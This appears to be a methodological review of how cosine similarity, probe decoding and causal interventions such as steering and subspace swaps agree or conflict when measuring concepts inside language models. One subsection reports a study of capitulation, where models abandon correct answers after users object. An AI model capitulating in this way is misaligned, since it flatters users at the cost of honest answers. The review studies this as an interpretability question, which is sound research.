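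Swapping can show what a subspace contains if the researcher predicts a specific answer. Suppose the last-digit subspace from 12 × 14 = 168 is swapped into 23 × 17 = 391. If the subspace contains only the last digit, the answer should change from 391 to 398. Kumar and colleagues instead measured the logit of 168, the source's full answer. That logit could rise because 168 also ends in 8 or because the subspace carries other parts of the answer.

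Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran a more specific test on Llama 3.1 8B, which represents the months as a circle. When they swapped subspace contents from a question asking for the month six months after August into an ordinary addition problem, the answer shifted to 14, the sum of 6 and 8. Across such swaps, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in later layers. The model evidently adds ordinary numbers and then converts the result to a month, rather than calculating by moving around the circle.

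A periodic shape may also be a better indicator of what the model uses in some models than in others. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) started from subspaces found by DAS and kept the directions closest to the periodic ones. These directions recovered most of the subspace's effect in Llama 3.1 8B but less than half of it in Gemma 4 12B.

### Correct answers and a single token

Kumar and colleagues analyzed only the problems that the model solved, which were 77% to 99.6% of the additions and 91% to 97% of the multiplications. On these problems, the correct last digit and the last digit of the model's answer are always the same, so no test can tell them apart. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included mistakes in *The Shape of Addition*, their study of how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. From the same activation, their probes could recover both the correct digit and the digit the model was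 about to write.

A weak effect is limited evidence here because the tests read and change only the "=" token. Deleting the probe subspaces for the main quantities at layer 4 changed average accuracy by less than two points in every model and task, but deleting them at layer 14 lowered GPT-J's accuracy on addition by 53 points. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's attention heads move the two numbers to the last token mostly in layers 9 to 14. A deletion at layer 4 leaves the numbers intact at their own tokens, where later layers can still retrieve them.

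The choice of layers also matters. In Llama, Kumar and colleagues read layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28, whereas Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to layer 18. Setting 28 neurons in that layer to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The four tests therefore examined Llama before and after the addition, but not at layer 18 itself.

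## What the cases share, and when the measures agree

The conflict varies among the seven cases because each study used a different set of measures. The table gives the main findings.

| Pair | Geometry | Decoding | Causal effect | Likeliest reason for the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender in debiased embeddings | No link with pronouns, but a link with first names | Yes: 89% and 97% accuracy | Missing | Debiasing removed one link out of several |
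| Phrase boundaries and BERT's predicted word | Missing | Yes: 83% and 85%, where guessing scores 59% | Almost none | BERT makes little use of them in its last layer |
| Date and the model's count of days | Angle no smaller than chance | Yes: R² of 0.99 | 0.6 points lost without the probe's directions | Other directions still carry the date |
| Truth and the model's "True" or "False" | Weak overlap, nine times chance | Yes: AUROC of 0.98 | 18% of answers flip without the probe's direction | Ranking features by alignment ignores how active they are |
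| Service and food in reviews | Yes: cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 | Varies: food moves the service score by 25% to 83% of a class gap | Missing | The probes' training texts paired the two opinions |
| Two concepts in artificial sentences | Missing | No: chance accuracy | Yes: steering one moves the others | Unclear: overlapping steering directions or a link in later layers |
| A quantity in a calculation and the model's answer | No cosine, but 81% of shapes are inherited | Yes: 89% of cells | 42% of shapes | Related quantities determine one another |

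None of these studies measured the cosine, cross-decoding and the causal effect for the same two concepts, as we did in the two-dimensional example. The date and truth studies come closest, but they pair a concept with the model's answer rather than with a second concept. Their geometric measures compare a probe with directions or features chosen for their influence on that answer. The evidence from these studies therefore mostly shows two measures conflicting at a time.

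### Faults of measurement

Some conflicts disappear when a researcher corrects the procedure without changing the network or the question. In those cases, the measures did not really disagree about the association.

Noise can lower any correlation between measures, but it probably does not explain any of the seven conflicts by itself. For example, the gap between a date probe's R² of 0.99 and a loss of only 0.6 points is too large for noise alone to explain. Noise matters more in comparisons with few units, such as the six grammatical properties in BERT, whose order changed with the baseline.

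Much of the conflict over gender comes from testing different words, since WEAT predicted bias in coreference systems far better when it used the task's own occupations and pronouns. Testing different layers can have a similar effect, as in the arithmetic study, which skipped the layer where Llama does the addition.

Ablation can remove too little, as it did with the date probe's directions, or too much, as it did when INLP erased dependency labels from BERT. A new probe trained after the ablation can detect information left behind, and comparing the ablation with random removals of equal size can reveal unrelated damage.

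Most of the conflict between decoding and causal effect in the truth study came from a flaw in how features were selected. It disappeared once the ranking accounted for how active the features were.

### Real differences in what is measured

Other conflicts remain after such corrections because the measures depend on different things: co-occurrence, geometry and use by later layers.

Whether co-occurrence counts as a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. If she is studying the network, a service probe that learned about food from an unbalanced sample is faulty, and balanced training texts mostly correct it. If she wants to know what a probe will respond to in ordinary reviews, the co-occurrence is part of what she is measuring. In multiplication, balancing the problems can't separate the last digit from the units product, because the units product determines the last digit.

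Debiasing did change the geometry of the embeddings, removing the association between "nurse" and "she" but not the one between "nurse" and "receptionist". A researcher who reports only one of these results describes only part of the association.

A difference in use is harder to establish, because a weak effect can also come from a poor ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that a successful probe does not guarantee a causal role, but it also describes a way to compare probes with DAS. A linear probe's weights define a subspace, as DAS does, but the two methods train it for different purposes. A researcher can therefore swap the contents of the probe's subspace between two inputs and score the result the same way as for DAS.

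If the swap fails, she still has to check whether a new probe can find the concept elsewhere in the activation. The phrase-boundary case in BERT comes closest to passing this check, because INLP repeats the removal until new linear probes fail. For dates, nobody has trained a new probe after the ablation, so the table's explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

### Do better probes have larger effects?

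If some conflicts between the measures come from poor directions, better directions should have larger effects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested this on capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one after the user objects. The association is therefore between an activation and the model's own reply.

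They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to the answers in four ways, for instance by expressing doubt or by claiming that an expert disagreed. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt separately for replies that switched away from the right answer and replies that kept it, then subtracted the second average from the first. They did this within each question so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones. Before collecting data, they set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 for a usable direction. Only the three largest models reached it.

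In three models, they removed the direction at every layer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Switches before removal | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

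The table only weakly supports Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that a probe's quality predicts its causal effect. The interval for the smallest model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had just as large an effect. The changes also do not follow the order of the AUROCs, since the model with the middle AUROC capitulated slightly more often after the removal. Only the contrast between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is reasonably clear, and those models differ in much more than the AUROC of one direction.

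The study shows that beating shuffled labels is a low standard. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B easily beat them (0.632 against a threshold of 0.580), yet removing it had no detectable effect. Deriving several directions of different quality in one model and removing each in turn would test the main claim more fairly. The researchers do not propose a general threshold, and the near-perfect date probe is a good reason not to.

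In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) also found that a probe was weak and steering had no useful effect. Liu studied errors on medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60% of attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, when always choosing the more common label would score 66.7%. Its AUROC was 0.672. None of 29 ways of steering noticeably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions, and the probe's confidence about a question had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering on it.

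The information still mattered to the model's answers, since erasing it with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures left accuracy about the same. Liu's explanation is that steering failed because the direction is not specific to this kind of error. About 88% of it aligned with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so steering would also disturb whatever else the model needs to answer correctly. A refusal direction was almost entirely specific by the same measure, and steering with it worked, but this comparison involves only two directions. A simpler explanation is that the signal "this answer is wrong" does not identify the right answer.

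### Three interventions on correctness

Of these cases, *The Confidence Manifold* comes closest to showing agreement among several methods. It studies the association between the correctness of an answer and a model's tendency to answer correctly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes detected correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in 11 models. The paper also tests for causal effects, using steering in six models and erasure and DAS in five.

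Only steering tests the model's output. The error rate was 2.8 to 10.0 points lower with the strongest steering along the correctness direction than with the strongest steering against it. Steering along directions at right angles to it changed the rate by −4.5 to +3.2 points. With 617 questions, the difference between two independent error rates near 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The three effects of 9 to 10 points are therefore clearly different from zero, but the other three are less certain. The scoring was crude because it compared the words of each reply with those of reference answers.

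Erasing the subspace lowered a probe's AUROC from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. The paper takes this as evidence that the subspace is necessary, but the result shows this only for the probe, because successful linear erasure has this effect by design, whether or not the model uses the information. DAS did not test the model's output either. It ran on stored activations, and a swap counted as a success if it flipped a classifier's prediction. The agreement between the probe, erasure and DAS therefore shows mainly that correctness is easy to decode from a few dimensions. It does not establish the paper's suggestion that the model's answers depend on at most five dimensions.

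Across the six models with steering results, probe AUROC did not predict the size of the steering effect. The correlation, calculated from the paper's figures, is about −0.2. Llama-3.2-3B had the best probe (AUROC 0.97) but a shift of only 5.3 points, while Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.93 and the largest shift, 10.0 points. The six AUROCs all fall between 0.91 and 0.97, so a relation over a wider range is still possible, but these results are not evidence for one.

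### When the cosine predicts steering

Cosine similarity can also measure how consistent the examples of a single concept are. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), uses it this way on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the answer that does not match the behavior from the activation for the answer that does, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector.

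Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose individual activation differences had a high cosine with the steering vector. It was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were further apart along that vector, which makes them easier to decode. Cosine similarity, decoding and causal effect therefore tend to agree across these behaviors, though only in one model.

The algebra gives one reason to expect this. Suppose we scale each difference dᵢ to length 1 and call their average v. Then

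average of cos(dᵢ, v) = average of (dᵢ·v) / ‖v‖ = v·v / ‖v‖ = ‖v‖

If the cosines average 0.2, v is a fifth as long as each difference, because the rest cancels out. Inconsistent examples therefore give a short vector that represents each of them poorly. If a researcher steers with such vectors without rescaling them, weaker steering may explain some of the relation between cosine and reliability.

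Braun also derived vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a low cosine between two vectors does not mean they have different effects.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this second use of the cosine on function vectors. A function vector is the difference between the mean activation after correct examples of a task and the mean activation after incorrect ones. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. Nadaf used 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, with eight prompt templates each, in six models, and checked whether a vector from one template works better on another template when the two templates' vectors have a high cosine.

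In an earlier study with three tasks, the cosine between two templates' vectors was not related to steering success on the other template within individual tasks. Pooling the tasks gave a correlation of −0.572, with more similar vectors transferring worse. Steering hardly worked for two of the three tasks, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected which task a pair of templates came from.

With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.199 to 0.126. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in success, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. A vector's success on its own template was a much better predictor of its success on other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

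These results are compatible with Braun's, because Braun compared behaviors and Nadaf compared pairs of templates. But consistent vectors don't guarantee that steering will work. Nadaf's vectors for spelling a word backwards agreed most closely across templates, yet steering succeeded less than 10% of the time in four of the six models. This may be because the models are bad at the task. In all six, steering worked better on tasks the model could already partly do without it, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87.

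Nadaf also reports that steering often works where decoding fails. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital city in up to 88% of cases, but the logit lens found it in at most 5.6%. The logit lens applies the language-model head to activations from earlier layers, and a result counted as correct if the answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Unlike a probe, the lens isn't trained, so it can miss information that a probe would find.

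The two percentages also come from different runs. Nadaf applied the lens to the model without steering, and at the last layer the lens gives the model's ordinary output, so a low score there mainly shows that the model would not have given the answer without steering. The scoring differed too. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, which is especially lenient when the task is to name a word's first letter, and that task had the largest gap. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered activations, it still found few answers in some Llama and Gemma tasks, but in Mistral it sometimes found more than 90%. Decoding and steering can therefore agree about a vector's effectiveness in one model family but not in another.

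### Shared features and shared subspaces

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two runs of the same model instead of two concepts. In one run the model answered a question directly, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers computed the cosine between the two runs' SAE coefficients at the answer position. They then removed the features active in both runs and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

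They split both measures at the median, so half of all cases had a large effect. Among the cases with high alignment, 54% did. That is an increase of 8% in relative terms but only four percentage points. If the two measures were normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share would be

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which gives a ρ of about 0.13. Alignment and effect were more closely related in late layers, except in Llama-3.1-8B, and sometimes negatively related in early ones.

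Removing the shared features still reduced the answer's probability almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active features, while removing random features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. So a measure can identify features that affect the answer even when its value doesn't predict how large the effect is. Alignment was also generally high, which left little variation to predict from.

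A closer agreement between decoding and causal effect comes from the study of months and addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues trained probes at layer 18 to predict the periodic components of a sum, and compared them with the subspaces that DAS had found for the model's answer. For a probe with weights w, they computed

overlap = length of the part of w inside the DAS subspace / length of w

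The overlap was substantial, even though the researchers trained the probes on the whole activation, using only addition. The same probes also overlapped with subspaces for calculations with months and other cyclic concepts. The components differed sensibly between tasks, and the one with a period of 100 overlapped only with the subspace for addition, the only task in which answers could exceed 100.

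This is the opposite of the date result, in which the probe was no closer to the DAS subspace than chance. Feucht and colleagues' probes predicted the answer and read a layer where the model was computing it. The date probe predicted one of the inputs and read layer 1. These differences could explain the opposite results, and a probe for the duration in a later layer of Gemma would show whether they matter.

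### Conditions for agreement

The table lists the conditions with at least some support. The last column counts the models behind each one.

| Condition | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures use the same words, and the task depends on those words | Katô and Miyao, for coreference | 2 types of word embedding |
| The two directions are nearly parallel, so their effects are similar | Xu and Sun | 3 |
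| The model can already perform the behavior | Nadaf | 6 |
| Training examples agree on a direction that separates them well | Braun | 1 |
| The probe predicts the answer at a layer where the model computes it | Feucht and colleagues | 1 |
| The direction has a high enough AUROC | Aamir and Bin Adil | 3, with a clear effect in 1 |
| The direction is specific to the behavior | Liu | 2, with one successful direction for comparison |

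The condition about parallel directions has the firmest basis, because it follows from algebra wherever the output responds linearly to steering. It is also the least useful, because directions for different concepts are rarely that close. The condition that the model must already have the ability has the broadest support, but it covers only when steering can work, not whether a cosine or a probe will predict the effect.

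Matching the words has a large effect in coreference and almost none in hate speech detection, so it cannot be sufficient. Consistent training examples are a promising condition because Braun tested 36 behaviors, but all in one model with 7 billion parameters. The evidence for a minimum AUROC is the weakest because it comes from one clear effect, and the six models in *The Confidence Manifold* show no sign that a better probe has a larger effect.

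## Which measure could anchor the others

Researchers who know when two measures tend to agree still don't know which one to believe when they conflict. Psychologists distinguish between convergent validity, which is how well measures agree when they are treated as equals, and criterion validity, which is how well a measure matches an already accepted standard. If causal effect is the accepted standard, then a cosine similarity that disagrees with it about "nurse" is wrong.

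Agreement cannot decide which measure should be the standard. Suppose a single shared quantity accounts for all the correlations among three measures. The correlation of measure 1 with that quantity is then

√(r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃)

In our invented matrix, the gender cosine correlates at 0.55 with decoding and 0.35 with the causal effect, and decoding correlates at 0.40 with the causal effect. The formula gives 0.69 for the cosine, 0.79 for decoding and 0.50 for the causal effect. The causal effect may score lowest only because the other two measures are arithmetically linked. To use a measure as the standard, we need an independent reason to think that it captures what the claim is about and independent evidence that its errors are small.

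### The argument for the causal effect

The causal effect is the most natural candidate, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. To say that a model associates "nurse" with "female" is to say something about how the first concept affects output that expresses the second.
2. Only an intervention on the first concept can show this.
3. The intervention changes that concept and nothing else that matters to the output.

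The first premise is a decision about what "association" means, and someone who studies how a model organizes its concepts could reject it. The second is reasonable, because neither a cosine nor a probe involves the later layers. The third is an empirical claim that researchers have to establish for each intervention, and it is by far the weakest. It fails, for example, if the "arithmetic truth" subspace discussed earlier encodes the model's upcoming judgment instead of the truth.

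### Swaps that work through an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can succeed even though the model does not normally use the swapped direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 · (first unit) + 2 · (second unit) + 1 · (third unit) = x

The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third carries the signal.

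Suppose a researcher takes the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 and swaps it into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if she had swapped the input. Swapping either of the first two units alone would leave the output at 1. Swapping along the combined direction changes the output because the first unit, which is disconnected, differs between the two runs, and the swap adds part of that difference to the second unit, which is dormant.

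Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one example, the model reads that Mary and John visited a store and John then handed some milk to someone. It has to supply the name that occurs only once, "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in the hidden units of one MLP block and then in the running sum. The block's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits.

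| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation also swaps the component along the DAS direction. If the model normally used that component, the larger swap should also have had an effect. The direction in the running sum doesn't have this problem, and it keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed.

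Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too. They apply the test of removing that part to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the test despite being considered faithful.

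This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder to length 1, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But after rescaling, the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden units, and the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because everything that affects this network's output lies along a single line, so this toy network can't be used to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the toy network's distinction between faithful and dormant directions artificial, because rotating the hidden units can reverse their roles.

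Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 solves about 92% of the problems. The preference measure can exaggerate small effects, since a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that produces one answer. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues had already defended the low share of flipped answers, arguing that several components often contribute to one decision and that three effects of this size would together change the answer.

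A successful swap does not show that the model ordinarily uses the swapped direction, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for such cases. In practice, the risk of being misled appears smaller for swaps in the running sum that flip most answers on new examples.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering raises a related problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's output cannot reveal which steering vector is the right one. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation. For weak steering, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then

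J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect even though they can point in very different directions.

The algebra is correct, but it applies only if J maps some vectors v₀ to zero. A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its number of activation coordinates, so the shape of J doesn't guarantee that any such vectors exist. J also varies between prompts, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

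Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as politeness. They added random directions at right angles to each steering vector and compared the scores of the resulting texts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their limit of 0.2. But random directions usually have little effect on any output, so this result would be likely even if J mapped no direction to zero. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of ten combinations of trait and model.

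They also compared two ways of deriving the vectors. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with them produced scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. This similarity is informative only if each vector's scores also differ clearly from those without steering, since two vectors with no effect would produce equally similar scores.

Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for the cosine than for the causal effect. In a model whose output is the second coordinate of its activation, steering with either (0, 1) or (3, 1) raises the output by 1, but the cosine with (1, 0) is 0 for the first vector and 0.95 for the second. The causal effect therefore still measures what a given vector does, though the researcher needs other evidence that the effective part of the vector represents "nurse" and not some other concept.

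### Activations that no text produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions easily create activations outside the model's normal range. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. With enough swaps, the same happens for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In language models, Grant and colleagues found activations outside the normal range with mean-difference patching, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS.

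A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers. It can be harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary texts leave inactive, even when the output changes as predicted. It may also cause changes the test doesn't detect, such as a new behavior on other prompts. Grant and colleagues stress that a departure alone doesn't invalidate a result, because the harm depends on the claim. They reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a training penalty for unnatural activations, and DAS remained equally accurate. They present this as a first step because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

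When concepts are correlated, separating them unavoidably requires some activations that no text produces. If every nurse in the texts is a woman, for example, replacing "female" with "male" while keeping "nurse" creates such an activation. Rejecting all of these activations would make it impossible to separate the two concepts. Researchers who use them can at least report how far each intervention moves the activation and check whether the result holds for the smallest moves.

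### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure directly how far interventions satisfy the third premise. They train separate probes, called validation probes, and compare their predictions before and after an intervention. Let δ be the distance between two probability distributions, from 0 to 1. When the intervention sets a property to a new value,

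completeness = 1 − δ(prediction afterwards, certainty of the new value)

When it removes a property with k possible values,

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(prediction afterwards, equal probabilities)

For any property that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction afterwards, prediction before) / (largest possible distance)

Selectivity here means leaving other properties unchanged, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

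The experiments use BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve is that of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table gives last-layer results at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: pushes the activation across the probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
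| Three gradient-based edits | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| INLP: removes the probes' directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: removes a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method scored highly on both criteria in every layer. The gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, so the best intervention depends on the layer.

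The comparison may be unfair to the two removal methods. Suppose that after a removal the validation probe gives every sentence a 95% probability of a singular subject. The probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural, but the formula gives a completeness of only 0.1 because the prediction is far from 50%. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may behave differently on activations unlike those in the probes' training data.

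This way of checking interventions also weakens the case for treating the causal effect as an independent standard. The checks rely on validation probes, so a researcher who uses the causal effect to judge decodability must first use decodability to judge the intervention. This circularity doesn't rule out the causal effect as a standard, because the probes only have to detect whether a property changed. But errors in the probes will carry over into the standard.

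### Maps that fit any network

A more general result concerns the rotation that DAS trains to make swaps fit a hypothesized algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any reversible map may replace the rotation. They prove that some map will then make any network match any algorithm perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
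- Different inputs always leave different activations, at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units to match the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and assign it the intermediate value the algorithm requires. After the swap, the map can return an activation that produces the required output, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

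Sutter and colleagues confirmed this using reversible neural networks as maps. On a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, they reached 100% accuracy on new examples in Pythia models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models too small to do the task. When the maps had to be linear, the match in Pythia-410M became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task, so this restriction restores much of the test's value.

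The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. In one test, even the flexible maps stayed near 50%, apparently because they were too small. Still, the experiments show that the problem can arise in practice. A researcher who uses causal tests must therefore decide in advance how the model encodes its information. It may be reasonable to assume a linear encoding, but linear probes and cosines also assume this.

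The causal effect can serve as a standard for the limited claim that a specified change to the activation altered the output on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues accept this kind of claim for refusal, but they do not accept that the intervention has found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will generalize to new attacks.

### Could a better cosine be the standard?

Researchers can compute cosines without disturbing the model. One obstacle to using them as the anchor is anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point in similar directions. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors at right angles. Any two activations then have a cosine of 4/5, whatever they represent. Subtracting one average activation from another cancels the common vector, so differences of means avoid this problem. Two such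 differences can still have a high cosine if the remaining variation is concentrated in a few dimensions.

Another obstacle is that a change of coordinates can alter the cosines without changing any prediction, as in our two-dimensional models. In one of the linear models that Steck and colleagues analyzed, such a change can make the cosine between any two different items zero.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a different inner product to avoid this problem. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its gender, and require such concepts to be at right angles. If γ is the language-model head's weight vector for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, their causal inner product of two directions a and b in the space of these weights is

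⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

For two directions u and v in activation space, the matching formula is uᵀ Cov(γ) v. Both values stay the same if we change the activations' coordinates and adjust the head to compensate.

Adding u to the last activation changes a token's logit by γ·u, so in the second formula, uᵀ Cov(γ) v is the covariance, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes caused by u and v. The corresponding cosine is their correlation. For example, if γ has two coordinates that vary equally across tokens and correlate at 0.5, the effects of steering along (1, 0) and (0, 1) also correlate at 0.5, although the ordinary cosine between these directions is 0. The new measure solves the coordinate problem by incorporating the effect on the output, so it can't provide an independent standard for the causal effect.

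The measure also applies only where the linear head is the last remaining step, not to earlier layers. It gives a fragment of a rare word as much weight as "she", and a different weighting of tokens would give different cosines. The main problem is that Park and colleagues require concepts that can vary independently to have directions at right angles. "Nurse" and "female" can vary independently, since nurses can be men. A nonzero cosine for this pair would therefore count as a failure of the assumptions, not as an association, so the measure is a poor standard for pairs like this.

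The ordinary cosine may still be less arbitrary than it seems from these arguments. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, accept that the training objective does not determine the ordinary inner product, but they show that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular in a simplified mathematical model. If this holds in real models, a large cosine is evidence that two concepts were not independent in the training text, but it does not show whether the model uses one to predict the other.

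### What decodability can establish alone

Successful decoding shows that a certain kind of decoder, such as a linear classifier, can recover a property from activations on a certain set of texts. For some purposes, this is enough. If a company wants to know whether someone with access to its stored activations could infer applicants' gender, a probe that is accurate on new applicants shows that they could, whatever the later layers do.

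Decodability also limits what a model can use. If the activations at a given layer contain nothing about the occupation, for any token, the later layers cannot respond to it. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the probe may just be too simple. Cross-decoding sets no such limit. In Model II, the occupation probe predicted gender at chance, yet the occupation direction had a large effect on the pronoun.

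Unrestricted probes are as uninformative as unrestricted alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely give every input a distinct activation, if we ignore rounding. A perfect decoder could then recover anything the input determines, even though the network has learned nothing. They compare their dilemma to the older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe may be. Decodability therefore cannot be the standard for claims about what a model has learned or uses.

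### Predicting behavior on new texts

Another option is to judge all three measures by how well they predict the model's behavior on texts that none of them used. For the nurse example, a researcher could have the model write letters of recommendation for people in different jobs and record the pronouns it uses. This behavior can be observed without assuming anything about how the model encodes concepts, and it is what many users care about.

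It also favors some measures over others. For example, the causal measure already uses the log-odds of "she", so it shares a method with an outcome based on pronouns. The choice of behavior also matters, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found different correlations for coreference and for hate speech. Two models may choose the same pronouns for different reasons, one because it links "she" to "nurse" and the other because it favors "she" after any occupation.

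The internal measures should also have to outperform a simple baseline, the pronouns the model uses on other prompts. A fair test would measure how much each one improves the prediction beyond what those pronouns already predict. The most demanding version would use new conditions, such as another language or a model after further training, where the model's ordinary behavior may predict poorly. A measure that passed would be useful for forecasting, but passing would not prove that it measures an association inside the model.

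### Reporting all three

Perhaps no anchor is needed, because the three measures capture different constructs. The cosine measures how similar two representations are, cross-decoding tests whether a distinction learned for one concept separates the other, and the causal effect measures influence on the output. A researcher would then report all three as a profile. Every combination of results was possible in the two-dimensional models, which supports this view. The view also avoids Borsboom's objection that a single attribute would have to cause all the scores, because it doesn't assume that the measures share one.

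Joshi and colleagues also argue that what researchers can discover about a system depends on how they interact with it. A magnetized and an unmagnetized iron filing look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Probes and interventions may likewise reveal different properties, without either being a faulty version of the other.

Someone could use a profile to explain away any conflict between measures. If steering and swapping disagree about "nurse", they could claim that the two methods measure separate constructs. To prevent this, each entry in the profile needs its own evidence of convergent validity. For example, two methods of measuring causal influence should agree with each other, and more closely than either agrees with the cosine.

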